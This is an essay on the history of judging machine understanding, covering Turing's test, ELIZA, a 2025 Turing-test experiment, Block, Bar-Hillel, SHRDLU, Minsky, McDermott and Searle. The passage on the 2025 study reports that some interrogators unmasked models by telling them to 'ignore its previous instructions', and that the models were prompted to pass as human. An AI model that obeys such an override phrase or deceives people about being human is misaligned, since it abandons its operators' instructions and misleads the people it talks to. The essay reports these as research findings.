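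Early success can also be good evidence if it removes the obstacle that was holding up the rest. The Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk lasted only twelve seconds, but Papert points out that their contribution was to build an airplane that a pilot could control instead of trying to build one that was stable by itself. People who knew that control had been the missing piece had good reason to expect longer flights soon. In 1957 nobody knew what obstacles stood between the Logic Theorist and a manager's judgment, so nobody could say how many of them the program had removed.

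## Understanding as convincing conversation: Turing's test from 1950 to 2025

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed conversation as a test for machines five years before work began on the Logic Theorist. Unlike theorem proving or chess, conversation can turn to any subject, and people usually find out whether someone has understood something by asking them about it.

### A game in place of a question

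In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) started from the question "Can machines think?" but replaced it with a game. If ordinary usage determined the meaning of "machine" and "think", an opinion poll would settle the answer, which he thought absurd.

In the first version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version that became standard, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine, both of which claim to be human, and has to pick out the person.

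Typing hides the voice and the body, which Turing thought irrelevant, and lets the interrogator raise almost any subject. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The imaginary witness takes 30 seconds over the sum and gets it wrong by 100. Turing expected a machine to make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect answers would give it away. He also accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person and fail for that reason, but this did not trouble him as long as some machine could pass.

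Turing uses the word "understands" in his reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing answered that nobody can check this in other people either, and that we rely on "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He compared the game, with the human witness left out, to an oral examination, which shows whether a student "really understands something" or has learned it like a parrot. He imagined an examiner asking a machine that had written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a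 typical winter's day. This is the performance sense of understanding, and Turing defends it by saying that we judge one another on the same evidence.

### The forecasts of 1950 and 1952

Turing made two predictions. The first was that by around 2000, people would be able to program a computer with about 10^9 bits of storage to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. That is 125 megabytes, some 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer of the time and half of what Turing estimated for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The 70% was a forecast, and he did not call it a pass mark. To fulfil the forecast, the machine would have to fool the interrogator in only three games out of ten, whereas an interrogator who could not tell the machine from a person would be wrong in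 five.

Turing also predicted that by the end of the century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

In January 1952 the BBC broadcast a discussion, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, between Turing, Jefferson, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the mathematician Max Newman. Newman asked how long it would be before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, and Turing replied at least a hundred years, which means 2052 or later. This is compatible with his 1950 forecast if the two are about different tests. The 1950 forecast is about an average interrogator with five minutes, while Newman, who knew a great deal about computers, was thinking of setting some of the questions himself. Turing evidently thought the five-minute game was much easier.

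### ELIZA

The best-known early conversation program was much simpler than anything Turing had in mind. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described it in *ELIZA* (1966). The program scans the user's text for keywords and picks the one with the highest rank. It then tries the templates attached to that keyword until one fits, and builds a reply using pieces of that text.

Suppose the user types "It seems that you hate me." One template for the keyword "you" matches any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". It splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The reply rule drops the first piece and puts the third into a stock phrase, which gives "What makes you think I hate you". A made-up verb would work just as well, because the procedure doesn't depend on what "hate" means. The program uses the ranks to choose a promising keyword. In "I know everybody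 laughed at me", "everybody" outranks "I", so the program asks who in particular the user is thinking of. If it finds no keyword, it types something like "Please go on" or returns to an earlier remark containing "my".

The best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum argued that users supplied most of the program's apparent understanding themselves, by assuming it had knowledge and purposes that would explain its replies.

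Some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. In a story that the philosopher Ned Block later repeated, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program in private. Weizenbaum concluded that it is easy to create an illusion of understanding, and perhaps also of credible judgment, and he saw a danger in this. He wrote that the crucial test of understanding is the ability to draw valid conclusions from what one is told, not the ability to keep a conversation going. For example, someone who hears that a man is unmarried, and later hears him mention his wife, can infer that he may be widowed or divorced. ELIZA could not make such inferences because it discarded nearly everything the user typed.

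Weizenbaum's alternative is also a performance test, because an examiner can run it by asking questions, but it is much harder to pass by evasion. Most of ELIZA's users were not trying to expose its weaknesses, and they had no person to compare it with, so their reactions are weak evidence of how it would have done in Turing's game.

### The experiment of 2025

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, tested ELIZA and three language models in that game. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California, San Diego, then repeated the experiment with 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person was due to play eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator typed to a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes and then had to say which was the person. The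 analysis covers 1,023 games. In earlier three-party tests with older language models, interrogators had correctly identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

Every language model played at least some of its games with a minimal prompt, which told it to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it the rules and some recent news. GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 also played with a longer prompt that described a character, a shy 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture, uses some slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words and doesn't pretend to know much. The program delayed each message to imitate reading and typing. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

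| System | Prompt | Students | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Character | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators cannot reliably tell it from a person. With the character prompt, both GPT-4.5 and Llama passed, and interrogators in both groups picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person. ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators weren't just guessing. A 2026 article in *Nature* cites this result in arguing that general AI has arrived.

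The interrogators' choice of topics weakens the result as evidence of understanding. In 61% of games they made small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing's examiner does, in only 12%. A language model assigned these categories, which overlap. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they mostly mentioned style or the flow of the conversation. The most accurate interrogators typed something bizarre to see what would happen, or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, borrows a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". Turing's examination on the sonnet is an example of aggressive probing, but most of these games were much closer to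 friendly conversation.

Two comparisons in the table suggest that the interrogators were judging whether the witness seemed like a person, rather than how much it understood. GPT-4.5 has the same knowledge and ability to draw conclusions under either prompt, yet the character prompt doubled its score. GPT-4o scored about the same as ELIZA, although it can easily work out that an unmarried man who mentions his wife may be a widower. Neither result would make sense if the scores measured understanding. A witness can seem like a person without being well informed, and one of the most reliable grounds for judging a witness human was that it *didn't* know something. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

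Jones and Bergen call the Turing test a test of "humanlikeness" and only indirectly of intelligence. They resist the conclusion that the models won by simple tricks, since a model has to seem more human than an actual person in the same game. This is a fair point about conversational skill, because a slangy style would not have saved a witness that lost track of what the interrogator was saying. But it doesn't show how much understanding a witness needs for five minutes of small talk, and GPT-4o's result suggests that more understanding doesn't help.

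### Block's machine

Longer games and tougher interrogators would fix this weakness. But Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that even a flawless test of conversation would not show that a machine is intelligent. He imagined a machine that replies sensibly to anything anyone might type for an hour. Only a finite number of conversations fit into that hour, so a team of programmers writes down every one in which the second party's replies make sense and stores them all in the machine. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It repeats this after each new sentence, keeping only the conversations that match everything typed so far. The machine can talk about anything, but Block gave it "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every clever reply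 it makes.

He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The man seems brilliant until someone finds out how he does it. Block concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on what produces it, which is the process sense. In his view, some ways of producing good answers disqualify a system, but a machine doesn't have to work as people do. Even Martians with quite different psychological mechanisms could be intelligent. John Searle's Chinese room, discussed in the next section, is another argument against judging by conversation alone.

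The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block put the number of conversations at 10^1500, more than the number of particles in the universe. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation such a table could cover. Spoken English carries about 17 bits of information per second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by roughly 100,000. A table that filled the universe and stored one bit in every Planck volume, a unit far smaller than any particle, could cover only 37 seconds. Making the universe ten times wider would add 0.6 seconds. Signals also take time to cross the table, which reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density would last less than six seconds. Aaronson (2011) points out in *Why Philosophers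 Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the resources the table needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation.

Shieber's formula also applies to the models of 2025. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At eight bits each, they come to about 3.2 trillion bits, enough for a lookup table covering two and a half seconds of conversation. Llama's conversations lasted five minutes, so it was not looking them up whole.

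Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition. If intelligence *is* the capacity for sensible conversation, then one imaginable counterexample refutes the definition, however large the machine would have to be. He was right, but someone who treats conversation as evidence of intelligence can ignore machines that cannot exist. This defence concedes that the process matters, because it relies on the claim that no stupid process could produce good conversation in the real world. The physical limits also exclude only the pure table. Block suggested that a much smaller table combined with ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most people, who misread questions, ramble and get bored. Nobody has a calculation that rules out every such mixture.

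The test can therefore support a claim of understanding in the performance sense, and the strength of the claim depends on what the interrogator asks. Passing a long examination of the kind Turing imagined would show that a system can explain itself and draw conclusions on many subjects. The 2025 games show that GPT-4.5 could follow and sustain casual talk well enough to pass for a human stranger, but they did not test whether it could master something unfamiliar. They also give little evidence of understanding in the world-involving sense, because GPT-4.5 was describing the life of an invented 19-year-old.

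### How the forecasts held up

Judged by the 2025 experiment, Turing's first prediction came true about 25 years late. Interrogators were right 27% of the time against GPT-4.5 with the character prompt, far below Turing's threshold of 70%. Even with the minimal prompt, they were right only 64% of the time against GPT-4.5 and 62% against Llama. But the threshold was easy to meet. Among the Prolific participants, ELIZA, a program from 1966, won 20 of 73 games, and two more wins would have brought the interrogators' accuracy against it below 70%.

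Turing was wrong about memory as far as anyone has shown, since Llama needs more than 3,000 times his figure. Ordinary computers had 10^9 bits by 2000, but nobody knew how to program them for the test. Turing had expected programming to be the main difficulty. He calculated that sixty people writing code by hand might finish in fifty years if none of their work had to be discarded, and suggested instead building a machine that could learn and then teaching it. He added that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside. The successful systems were developed in much this way, although they learned mostly from text.

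The date implied by Turing's longer estimate, from 1952, is still decades away. Jones and Bergen barred no questions, but their interrogators were ordinary people with little at stake. The researchers suggest trying experts, longer games and rewards for accuracy. Knowing more about language models did not consistently help interrogators identify the machine. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4.5, so Turing's 1952 estimate may well prove too cautious.

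Rapaport splits Turing's prediction about language in two. The use of words has changed, since people now talk to these systems every day, ask them for advice and treat their answers as they would an expert's. General educated opinion has not followed. In 2026 people can say without objection that a chatbot is "thinking" while they wait for its answer, but they should still expect to be contradicted if they say it in a philosophy seminar. Rapaport thinks that language models may not be intelligent, and that it matters more whether people take them to be.

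## Understanding as correct answers in a small world: translation, SHRDLU and Minsky's forecasts

From the 1950s to the 1970s, researchers wrote programs to translate text and to answer questions such as what is in a box. The output of these programs could be wrong, whereas small talk rarely has a wrong answer, which is partly why a program as simple as ELIZA could keep it up. Some researchers took correct output as a sign that the programs understood language or soon would.

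### The box in the pen

In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University publicly demonstrated a computer translating some sixty Russian sentences into English. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar, and its makers had picked the sentences to suit it. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, said that in five years, perhaps three, machines might be translating in important fields. Spending on machine translation research then grew, reaching about $3 million in 1958, compared with about $10,000 in 1952, according to *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960). Bar-Hillel adds that in 1952 probably only one person in the world worked on the subject more than half-time.

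That person was Yehoshua Bar-Hillel himself, a logician who had begun work on translation at MIT in 1951. He thought early progress had misled his colleagues. They had solved many problems fairly easily, and an expert reader could often make good sense of the output, so a working system seemed "just around the corner". But they had solved the simplest problems, and the few that remained were very hard.

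In an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), Bar-Hillel used arithmetic to show how a translation program can seem closer to success than it is. A Russian sentence of twenty words, more than half of which have several possible English translations, allows tens of thousands of combinations. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four, only 3^4 = 81 combinations remain, and the program seems to have done more than 99% of the work. But the last four words may need a kind of information that the program doesn't have. Bar-Hillel borrowed the name "80% fallacy" for this mistake. He expected the last 20% of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few percent to stay permanently out of reach. This is the first-step fallacy with an explanation: people solve the easy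 cases first, so the share they have solved is a poor guide to the effort that remains.

In his best-known example, a child looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or a playpen, and many languages have different words for the two. Readers choose the playpen without noticing the choice, because they know that a toy box fits into a playpen and not into a fountain pen. That fact was in neither the story nor any dictionary of the time.

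Warren Weaver, the mathematician whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, had suggested that a machine could settle the meaning of a word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text. A rule that uses neighbouring words might correctly choose the writing tool in "The pen was in the inkstand", but it would make the same choice in "The inkstand was in the pen". His argument runs roughly like this:

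1. Some ordinary sentences have only one correct translation, and finding it takes facts about the world that the text leaves out.
2. A machine that translates such sentences reliably must therefore have those facts or be able to infer them.
3. People know too many facts for anyone to list, and nobody knows how to make a machine infer them as people do.
4. So no machine can translate as reliably as a qualified person without human help.

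Colleagues objected to the third step and asked why they couldn't simply give the machine the knowledge. Bar-Hillel answered that the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on endlessly. People don't store these facts one by one. Bar-Hillel admitted that a machine might one day make such inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for one.

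This supports a forecast about the near future, but not his stronger claim that no "imaginable" program could pick the right meaning of "pen", because the lack of a proposal in 1960 is weak evidence about later proposals. Still, his account of what was holding translation back persuaded people who knew the field. Oettinger (1963), who worked on translation at Harvard, agreed with its main outlines and blamed the inflated hopes on "over-zealous propagandists" and wishful users. In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reported that it saw no prospect of useful machine translation any time soon, and American funding dried up.

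### A program that knew about blocks

Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, thought every translation project had failed for the same reason, that "the computer didn't know what it was talking about". His thesis, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971), describes a program written in response. It contained knowledge of its subject, a table with a box and some toy blocks and pyramids on it. Seymour Papert, who had written the reply to Dreyfus, supervised the thesis. The program, which became known as SHRDLU, had a vocabulary of about 200 words. Users typed commands and questions in English, and a simulated arm moved simulated blocks on a screen.

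The thesis follows the command "Pick up a big red block" through the program:

1. The sentence begins with a verb, so the program treats it as a command.
2. The dictionary marks "pick" as a verb that can combine with a word like "up", and "pick up" as needing an object. The program therefore looks for a noun phrase.
3. It reads "a", which makes the phrase singular and indefinite, then the adjectives "big" and "red", then the noun "block", and checks that "a" and "block" agree in number.
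4. It turns the phrase into a description that it can compare with its model of the table. A block is a movable rectangular object, and "big" means larger than a cube 200 units on a side. It searches the model for a red object that fits.
5. To pick the block up, the hand must grasp it, and for that the top of the block must be clear. A green block is standing on it, so removing the green block becomes a new goal. That goal leads to others, such as finding a free space on the table.
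6. The program completes the plan before the arm moves. If part of the plan fails, it goes back and tries another way. Then the arm carries out the plan, and the program prints "OK".

In practice these steps overlapped. The program checked the meaning of each phrase as soon as it found the phrase, and dropped any grammatical reading that made no sense given what was on the table. For example, "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can mean putting the pyramid that is on the block into the box, or putting the pyramid onto the block that is in the box. In the program's model, the block was in the box and the pyramid was not on it, so the program took the second reading. It settled the meaning of the sentence with a fact that the sentence leaves out, as Bar-Hillel had said a translator must.

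SHRDLU's design also partly answered his point about the chairs. The program stored the dimensions of each object and compared them when a question required it, so it did not need a list of which objects were taller than which.

In the most impressive part of the sample dialogue, the program explains its actions. The user had asked for a stack of both red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid, and to build it the arm had moved a small green pyramid out of the way. When the user later asked why it had picked up the pyramid, the program answered "To get rid of it". The user kept asking why. The next three answers were that it was clearing off the red cube, that this was to put the cube on a large green one, and that it was building the stack. The last answer was "Because you asked me to."

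These answers came from a record that the program kept while it worked. Whenever it completed one of its larger goals, it stored that goal together with the goal that had led to it. Each "why" moved the program one step up this chain, which ended at a symbol for a request from the user. The answers were true because the goals they named had produced the movements. Within its small world, SHRDLU has a good claim to understanding in the process sense because its replies, unlike ELIZA's, depended on a correct model of what the user was talking about.

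### Why the method stayed on the table

The blocks world was easy to reason about because the program had complete information. It stored the position of every object, and only the arm could change anything. When the user claimed that there had been five blocks to the left of the box, the program answered that there had been only four. In a kitchen or a city, nobody has a complete list of objects, so a program can't conclude that something is absent just because it isn't on the program's list.

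The meanings were also specific to the table. A cube 200 units on a side is a reasonable dividing line between big and small toy blocks, but a big mosquito is smaller than a small elephant. Winograd had designed the program to let users define some new words in English. Told that a "steeple" is a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, it could find or build one, because it already had all the concepts in the definition. He admitted that this was "a bit deceptive". To learn "face", as in the face of a block, the program would have needed a new category for parts of objects that are not themselves objects, and someone would have had to adjust the rest of the model to fit.

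Winograd's example of what the program couldn't do is very close to Bar-Hillel's. If someone puts a heavy book on a table "and it broke", "it" is probably the table, but if they put a butterfly wing on the table, "it" is the wing. To choose correctly, a program needs some idea of how likely each thing is to break. SHRDLU could use only definite facts, such as that no block is in the box, or that tables can't pick things up. Its world contained no facts about what usually happens, and these make up most of common sense.

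Winograd wrote that a larger body of knowledge would have to be highly structured, and that the hard question was what structure it needed. He did not expect more memory to solve the problem. Others hoped to build many small worlds and join them. In a 1970 research proposal, Minsky and Papert called these "micro-worlds" and conceded that "almost every statement about them would be literally false" of the real world. Nobody found a way to combine such worlds into everyday knowledge. In a 1991 interview, Winograd said that pressure to produce demonstrations had led AI researchers to build "Potemkin villages", which looked good in the demo but lacked the structure to work more generally.

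### What Minsky forecast, and on what evidence

Marvin Minsky, who had co-founded the MIT laboratory where Winograd worked, made the best-known forecasts of the period. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) he was modest about existing programs, which proved undistinguished theorems, occasionally beat their designers at games and told hand-printed letters apart. Even so, he thought people were about to enter an era "quite possibly dominated" by "intelligent problem-solving machines". He gave no date and said that guessing about the future was not his purpose, so it is hard to judge whether this forecast was right or wrong.

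In his 1967 textbook *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines*, Minsky said he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline was between 1992 and 1997, and the forecast failed. In 1997 a computer could beat the world chess champion, but no program could reliably follow a children's story.

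Part of Minsky's evidence was that machines had begun to handle "ordinary-language expressions". SHRDLU did not exist yet, and the leading example was STUDENT, which his doctoral student Daniel Bobrow had finished in 1964 and which Minsky described in *Scientific American* in 1966. STUDENT solved algebra problems written in English. In one, the number of customers Tom gets is twice the square of 20% of the number of advertisements he runs, and he runs 45. The program treated "the number of customers Tom gets" as the name of an unknown, turned words like "twice" and "square" into operations, and solved the equation. Twenty percent of 45 is 9, the square of 9 is 81, and twice that is 162.

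Bobrow defined a program as understanding a subset of English if it accepts sentences in that subset and answers questions from the information in them. This is the performance sense, limited to a small range of sentences, and STUDENT met the definition. But it had no information about what customers or advertisements were, and it would have solved the problem just as well with nonsense words in their place. Bobrow also reported that it would misread a phrase like "the number of times I went to the movies" as a multiplication, because it always treated "times" as an instruction to multiply. A forecast about nearly all "compartments of intellect" needed evidence of understanding that carries over from one subject to another, and STUDENT could answer algebra problems correctly because they require so little of that.

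A third forecast is much more extreme, and Minsky may never have made it. On 20 November 1970, *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The article quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Within months, he reportedly said, the machine would be at genius level.

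Darrach printed the quotation as Minsky's own words and wrote that he had checked the prophecy with other researchers. Many of them found the timetable wishful, and commonly said "give us 15 years". This suggests that he had a specific claim to show them and didn't make it up while writing. But Minsky denied having said it, and people who worked on Shakey complained that the article greatly exaggerated what the robot could do, which makes Darrach a poor witness on technical matters. The timetable also fits badly with the textbook of three years earlier, since it would have moved the deadline from the 1990s to between 1973 and 1978.

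A speaker can be bolder with a reporter than in a textbook, so the mismatch doesn't settle whether the quotation is accurate. Still, Darrach's article is the only real evidence for it, and it is safer to judge Minsky by the sentence he published himself. That forecast was wrong by decades, which is enough to support the point people usually make with the *Life* quotation.

### Programs with parts named UNDERSTAND

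Some of the confusion came from the names programmers gave their procedures. A computer runs a procedure the same way whatever it is called. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott, an AI researcher who had worked at MIT, complained that his colleagues gave procedures names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL and then believed the names were accurate. He called these names "wishful mnemonics" and argued that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was meant to show, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself".

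McDermott proposed that the researcher rename the loop "G0034" and see whether he could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. He applied the idea to GPS, the program from the makers of the Logic Theorist. The name "General Problem Solver" had caused much needless excitement, and he suggested "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead. He also discussed PLANNER, the programming language in which SHRDLU did its reasoning. A PLANNER program states a GOAL, and McDermott wrote that typing the word can give a programmer the illusion of enormous power. Typing the corresponding commands in a successor language he had helped design, FETCH and TRY-NEXT, gave nobody that feeling.

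SHRDLU passes this test for some words, such as "support", and fails it for others, such as "like". In Winograd's thesis the user says, "I like blocks which are not red", adds that he doesn't like anything that supports a pyramid, and then asks whether he likes anything in the box. In a later version of the dialogue, which the web page *SHRDLU the Robot* takes from a philosophy textbook, the user says "own" instead of "like", and the program gives the same answer. In the program, liking was only a link between a person and an object, and any other verb would have worked as well. By contrast, the program used "support" to decide what had to move before the arm could lift a block, where a block could go and what was on top of what. If someone renamed it G0034, a patient reader could still work out from the rest of the program that it meant something like holding up.

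McDermott's paper also ridicules the researcher who lists the faults of version I of a program and then behaves as if he had written version II. Other people assume that he has solved the problem, so nobody works on it. Jocelyn Ireson-Paine, a programmer who reviewed the paper 33 years later, thought that this still happened. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell extended McDermott's complaint about names from programs to benchmarks. Researchers name a test after the skill they hope it measures, and a high score then leads to headlines such as "Computers are getting better than humans at reading".

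### Schank's restaurant stories

Roger Schank, at Yale, tried to give programs some of the everyday knowledge that SHRDLU lacked. He worked with Robert Abelson, the psychologist who had distinguished "reasoning" from "inference" in 1975. *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding* (1977) set out their main idea, the script, which is a stored outline of a familiar kind of event. The restaurant script has roles, such as customer and waiter, and scenes in a standard order, in which the customer enters, orders, eats, pays and leaves.

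A program with this script matches the sentences of a story to the scenes and fills in what the story leaves out. Suppose a man orders a hamburger, likes it when it comes, leaves the waitress a large tip and pays. The story doesn't mention that he ate, but eating comes between ordering and paying in the script, so the program can answer that he did. If the hamburger arrives burned and the man storms out without paying, the right answer is that he probably didn't eat it. To answer such questions, a program needs facts that the text doesn't contain, as Bar-Hillel had required, and scripts supply some of them. But people had to write each script by hand, and a restaurant script doesn't help with a story about a divorce.

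### Searle's room

The philosopher John Searle used these programs in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) to argue against what he called strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands the story and that the program explains how people understand it. He said he was not attributing this view to Schank.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. Unknown to him, they are a script, a story and some questions about the story. He also has a book of rules in English that tells him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to which others, going only by their shapes. The rules are so good that his answers look like those of a native speaker. He is doing what Schank's computer does, and he understands nothing. If someone hands him a story in English, he answers just as well, but this time he knows that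 the story is about a hamburger. As an argument:

1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then whoever runs it understands Chinese.
2. In the room, Searle runs the program.
3. In the room, Searle does not understand Chinese.
4. So running the right program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle's argument does not depend on how the program works. He pointed out that it also applies to SHRDLU, ELIZA and any other program.

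The systems reply, which Searle had heard at Berkeley, holds that the first premise considers the wrong candidate for understanding. Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese although he does not. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that any of the symbols meant "hamburger". He also found it absurd that adding bits of paper to a man who doesn't understand Chinese could create a system that does.

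The answer about memorizing works only if a person understands whatever any system inside him understands. Defenders of the reply deny this. One computer can run a program that imitates a different computer, and the imitation can have a fault that the machine running it lacks. In the same way, a man who carried out the rules in his head might support a second understander whose thoughts he couldn't share. Searle objected that defenders were assuming that the system understands, which was the point in dispute. He is right that they give no reason to believe it. But they don't need one to block his argument, which is meant to prove that nothing in the room understands.

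The scale of the example also makes it a poor guide. Searle pictured one man with a rule book, but a book that let him answer questions like a native speaker would be enormous. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models in the 2025 Turing test, performs roughly 810 billion additions and multiplications for each word or piece of a word. A person doing one per second would take about 26,000 years to produce the first word or piece. People have no reliable intuitions about whether a process like that would amount to understanding. This doesn't show that the process understands, and Searle would say that size is irrelevant, but it makes the answer seem less obvious.

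Defenders of the robot reply, which Searle associated with Yale, concede that a computer shut in a room doesn't understand. They propose putting it in a robot that sees through a camera and can move about, hammer nails and eat, so that the word "hamburger" would be connected with hamburgers. SHRDLU is a natural test case, because Winograd wrote that its three basic commands to the simulated arm could in theory be sent straight to a real one. Searle noted that adding causal connections with the world means giving up the claim that running a program is enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and still has only shapes to work with. A defender can add the systems reply and say that the whole robot understands, in which case Searle has to rely on his answer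 to that reply.

The parties often seem to disagree about one fact, but they are asking for different things:

| Position | A system understands the hamburger story if | Sense of "understand" |
|---|---|---|
| Strong claim for Schank's programs | it answers questions correctly, including about what the story omits | Performance |
| Systems reply | the whole is organized so that it works out the answers in the right way | Process |
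| Robot reply | its words are connected with real hamburgers through perception and action | World-involving |
| Searle | the words mean something to it, which takes a brain or something with the same causal powers | World-involving, with a requirement about what the system is made of |

Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines, but he denied that a program alone could produce thought. He compared a simulated mind to a simulated rainstorm, which leaves nobody wet. If he is right, correct answers never establish understanding in his sense. For the same reason, his argument can't help anyone judge progress toward general intelligence. That requires distinguishing ELIZA from SHRDLU, since only SHRDLU consulted a model of what the user was talking about, but his argument applies equally to both.

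### The pen today

Bar-Hillel (1962) repeated that fully automatic translation, even of scientific texts, "will never approach that of qualified human translators". For a long time he seemed to be right. In 2016 Google moved its translation service to neural networks trained on very large numbers of translated sentences. In Google's own tests, the new system made about 60% fewer errors on average than the old one. Current language models, given the story of the toy box, take "pen" to mean a playpen.

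That sentence has been in print since 1960, so it may have been in a model's training data. New examples of the same kind are better evidence. Winograd's thesis has a pair of sentences in which city councilmen refuse some women a permit, in one because "they" feared violence and in the other because "they" advocated revolution. Changing the verb changes who "they" refers to. In 2012 Hector Levesque and two colleagues turned this pattern into a test, the Winograd Schema Challenge. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reported in *WinoGrande* that a language model scored about 90% on it. On their own larger set, from which they had removed word associations that gave away the answers, the best model scored 79% and people scored 94%. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on that set in 2023.

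These systems got around the third step of Bar-Hillel's argument. He had assumed that a machine must get its facts either from the text in front of it or from an encyclopedia that someone writes. Neural networks get them, or something that does the same job, from the way people write about boxes and pens in millions of other texts. Nobody has to list the facts, so it doesn't matter that the list would be endless. Bar-Hillel was wrong to warn researchers against expecting much from statistics. But in the same survey he also wrote that machines which cannot learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", would never consistently produce good translations, and no hand-written system ever has.

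Bar-Hillel also warned against settling for a smooth translation that was right about 95% of the time, as some groups wanted to do. He thought this worse than clumsy output, because readers would have few clues to where the mistakes were. In 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that their system matched human quality in translating Chinese news. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk then asked professional translators to compare machine and human versions. The translators favoured the human versions more strongly when they saw whole documents, because single sentences tend to hide the kind of errors the system made. Translation has improved a great deal since then, but where a mistake would be costly, as in contracts or medical instructions, agencies still pay people to check the output, the partnership Bar-Hillel recommended.

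So a machine can pick the right meaning of "pen", and in the performance sense Bar-Hillel's claim is false. Google's 2016 system translated news and web pages well enough for hundreds of millions of people to use it, but it could do nothing else, not even answer a question about a text it had just translated. Translating well is therefore not strong evidence of general intelligence, though it would have been if translation required the knowledge of an intelligent reader, as Bar-Hillel believed.

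## Judgment as expert rules: MYCIN and the forecasts of the 1970s and 1980s

By the mid-1970s most AI researchers no longer expected a general problem solver soon, and many had turned to programs for a single profession, which became known as expert systems. Each stored the rules that specialists in a narrow field used, or said they used. Herbert Simon had claimed in 1957 that rules of thumb lie behind a manager's judgment. Expert systems let researchers test a similar idea, because other specialists could grade the results.

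### How MYCIN chose an antibiotic

The best-known expert system was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s. It advised doctors on blood infections and later on meningitis. In a severe case, the evidence about the organism is nearly always incomplete for the first day or two, and the patient may not live that long without treatment. The doctor has to use what people ordinarily call judgment to choose drugs that cover the likely organisms without prescribing too many.

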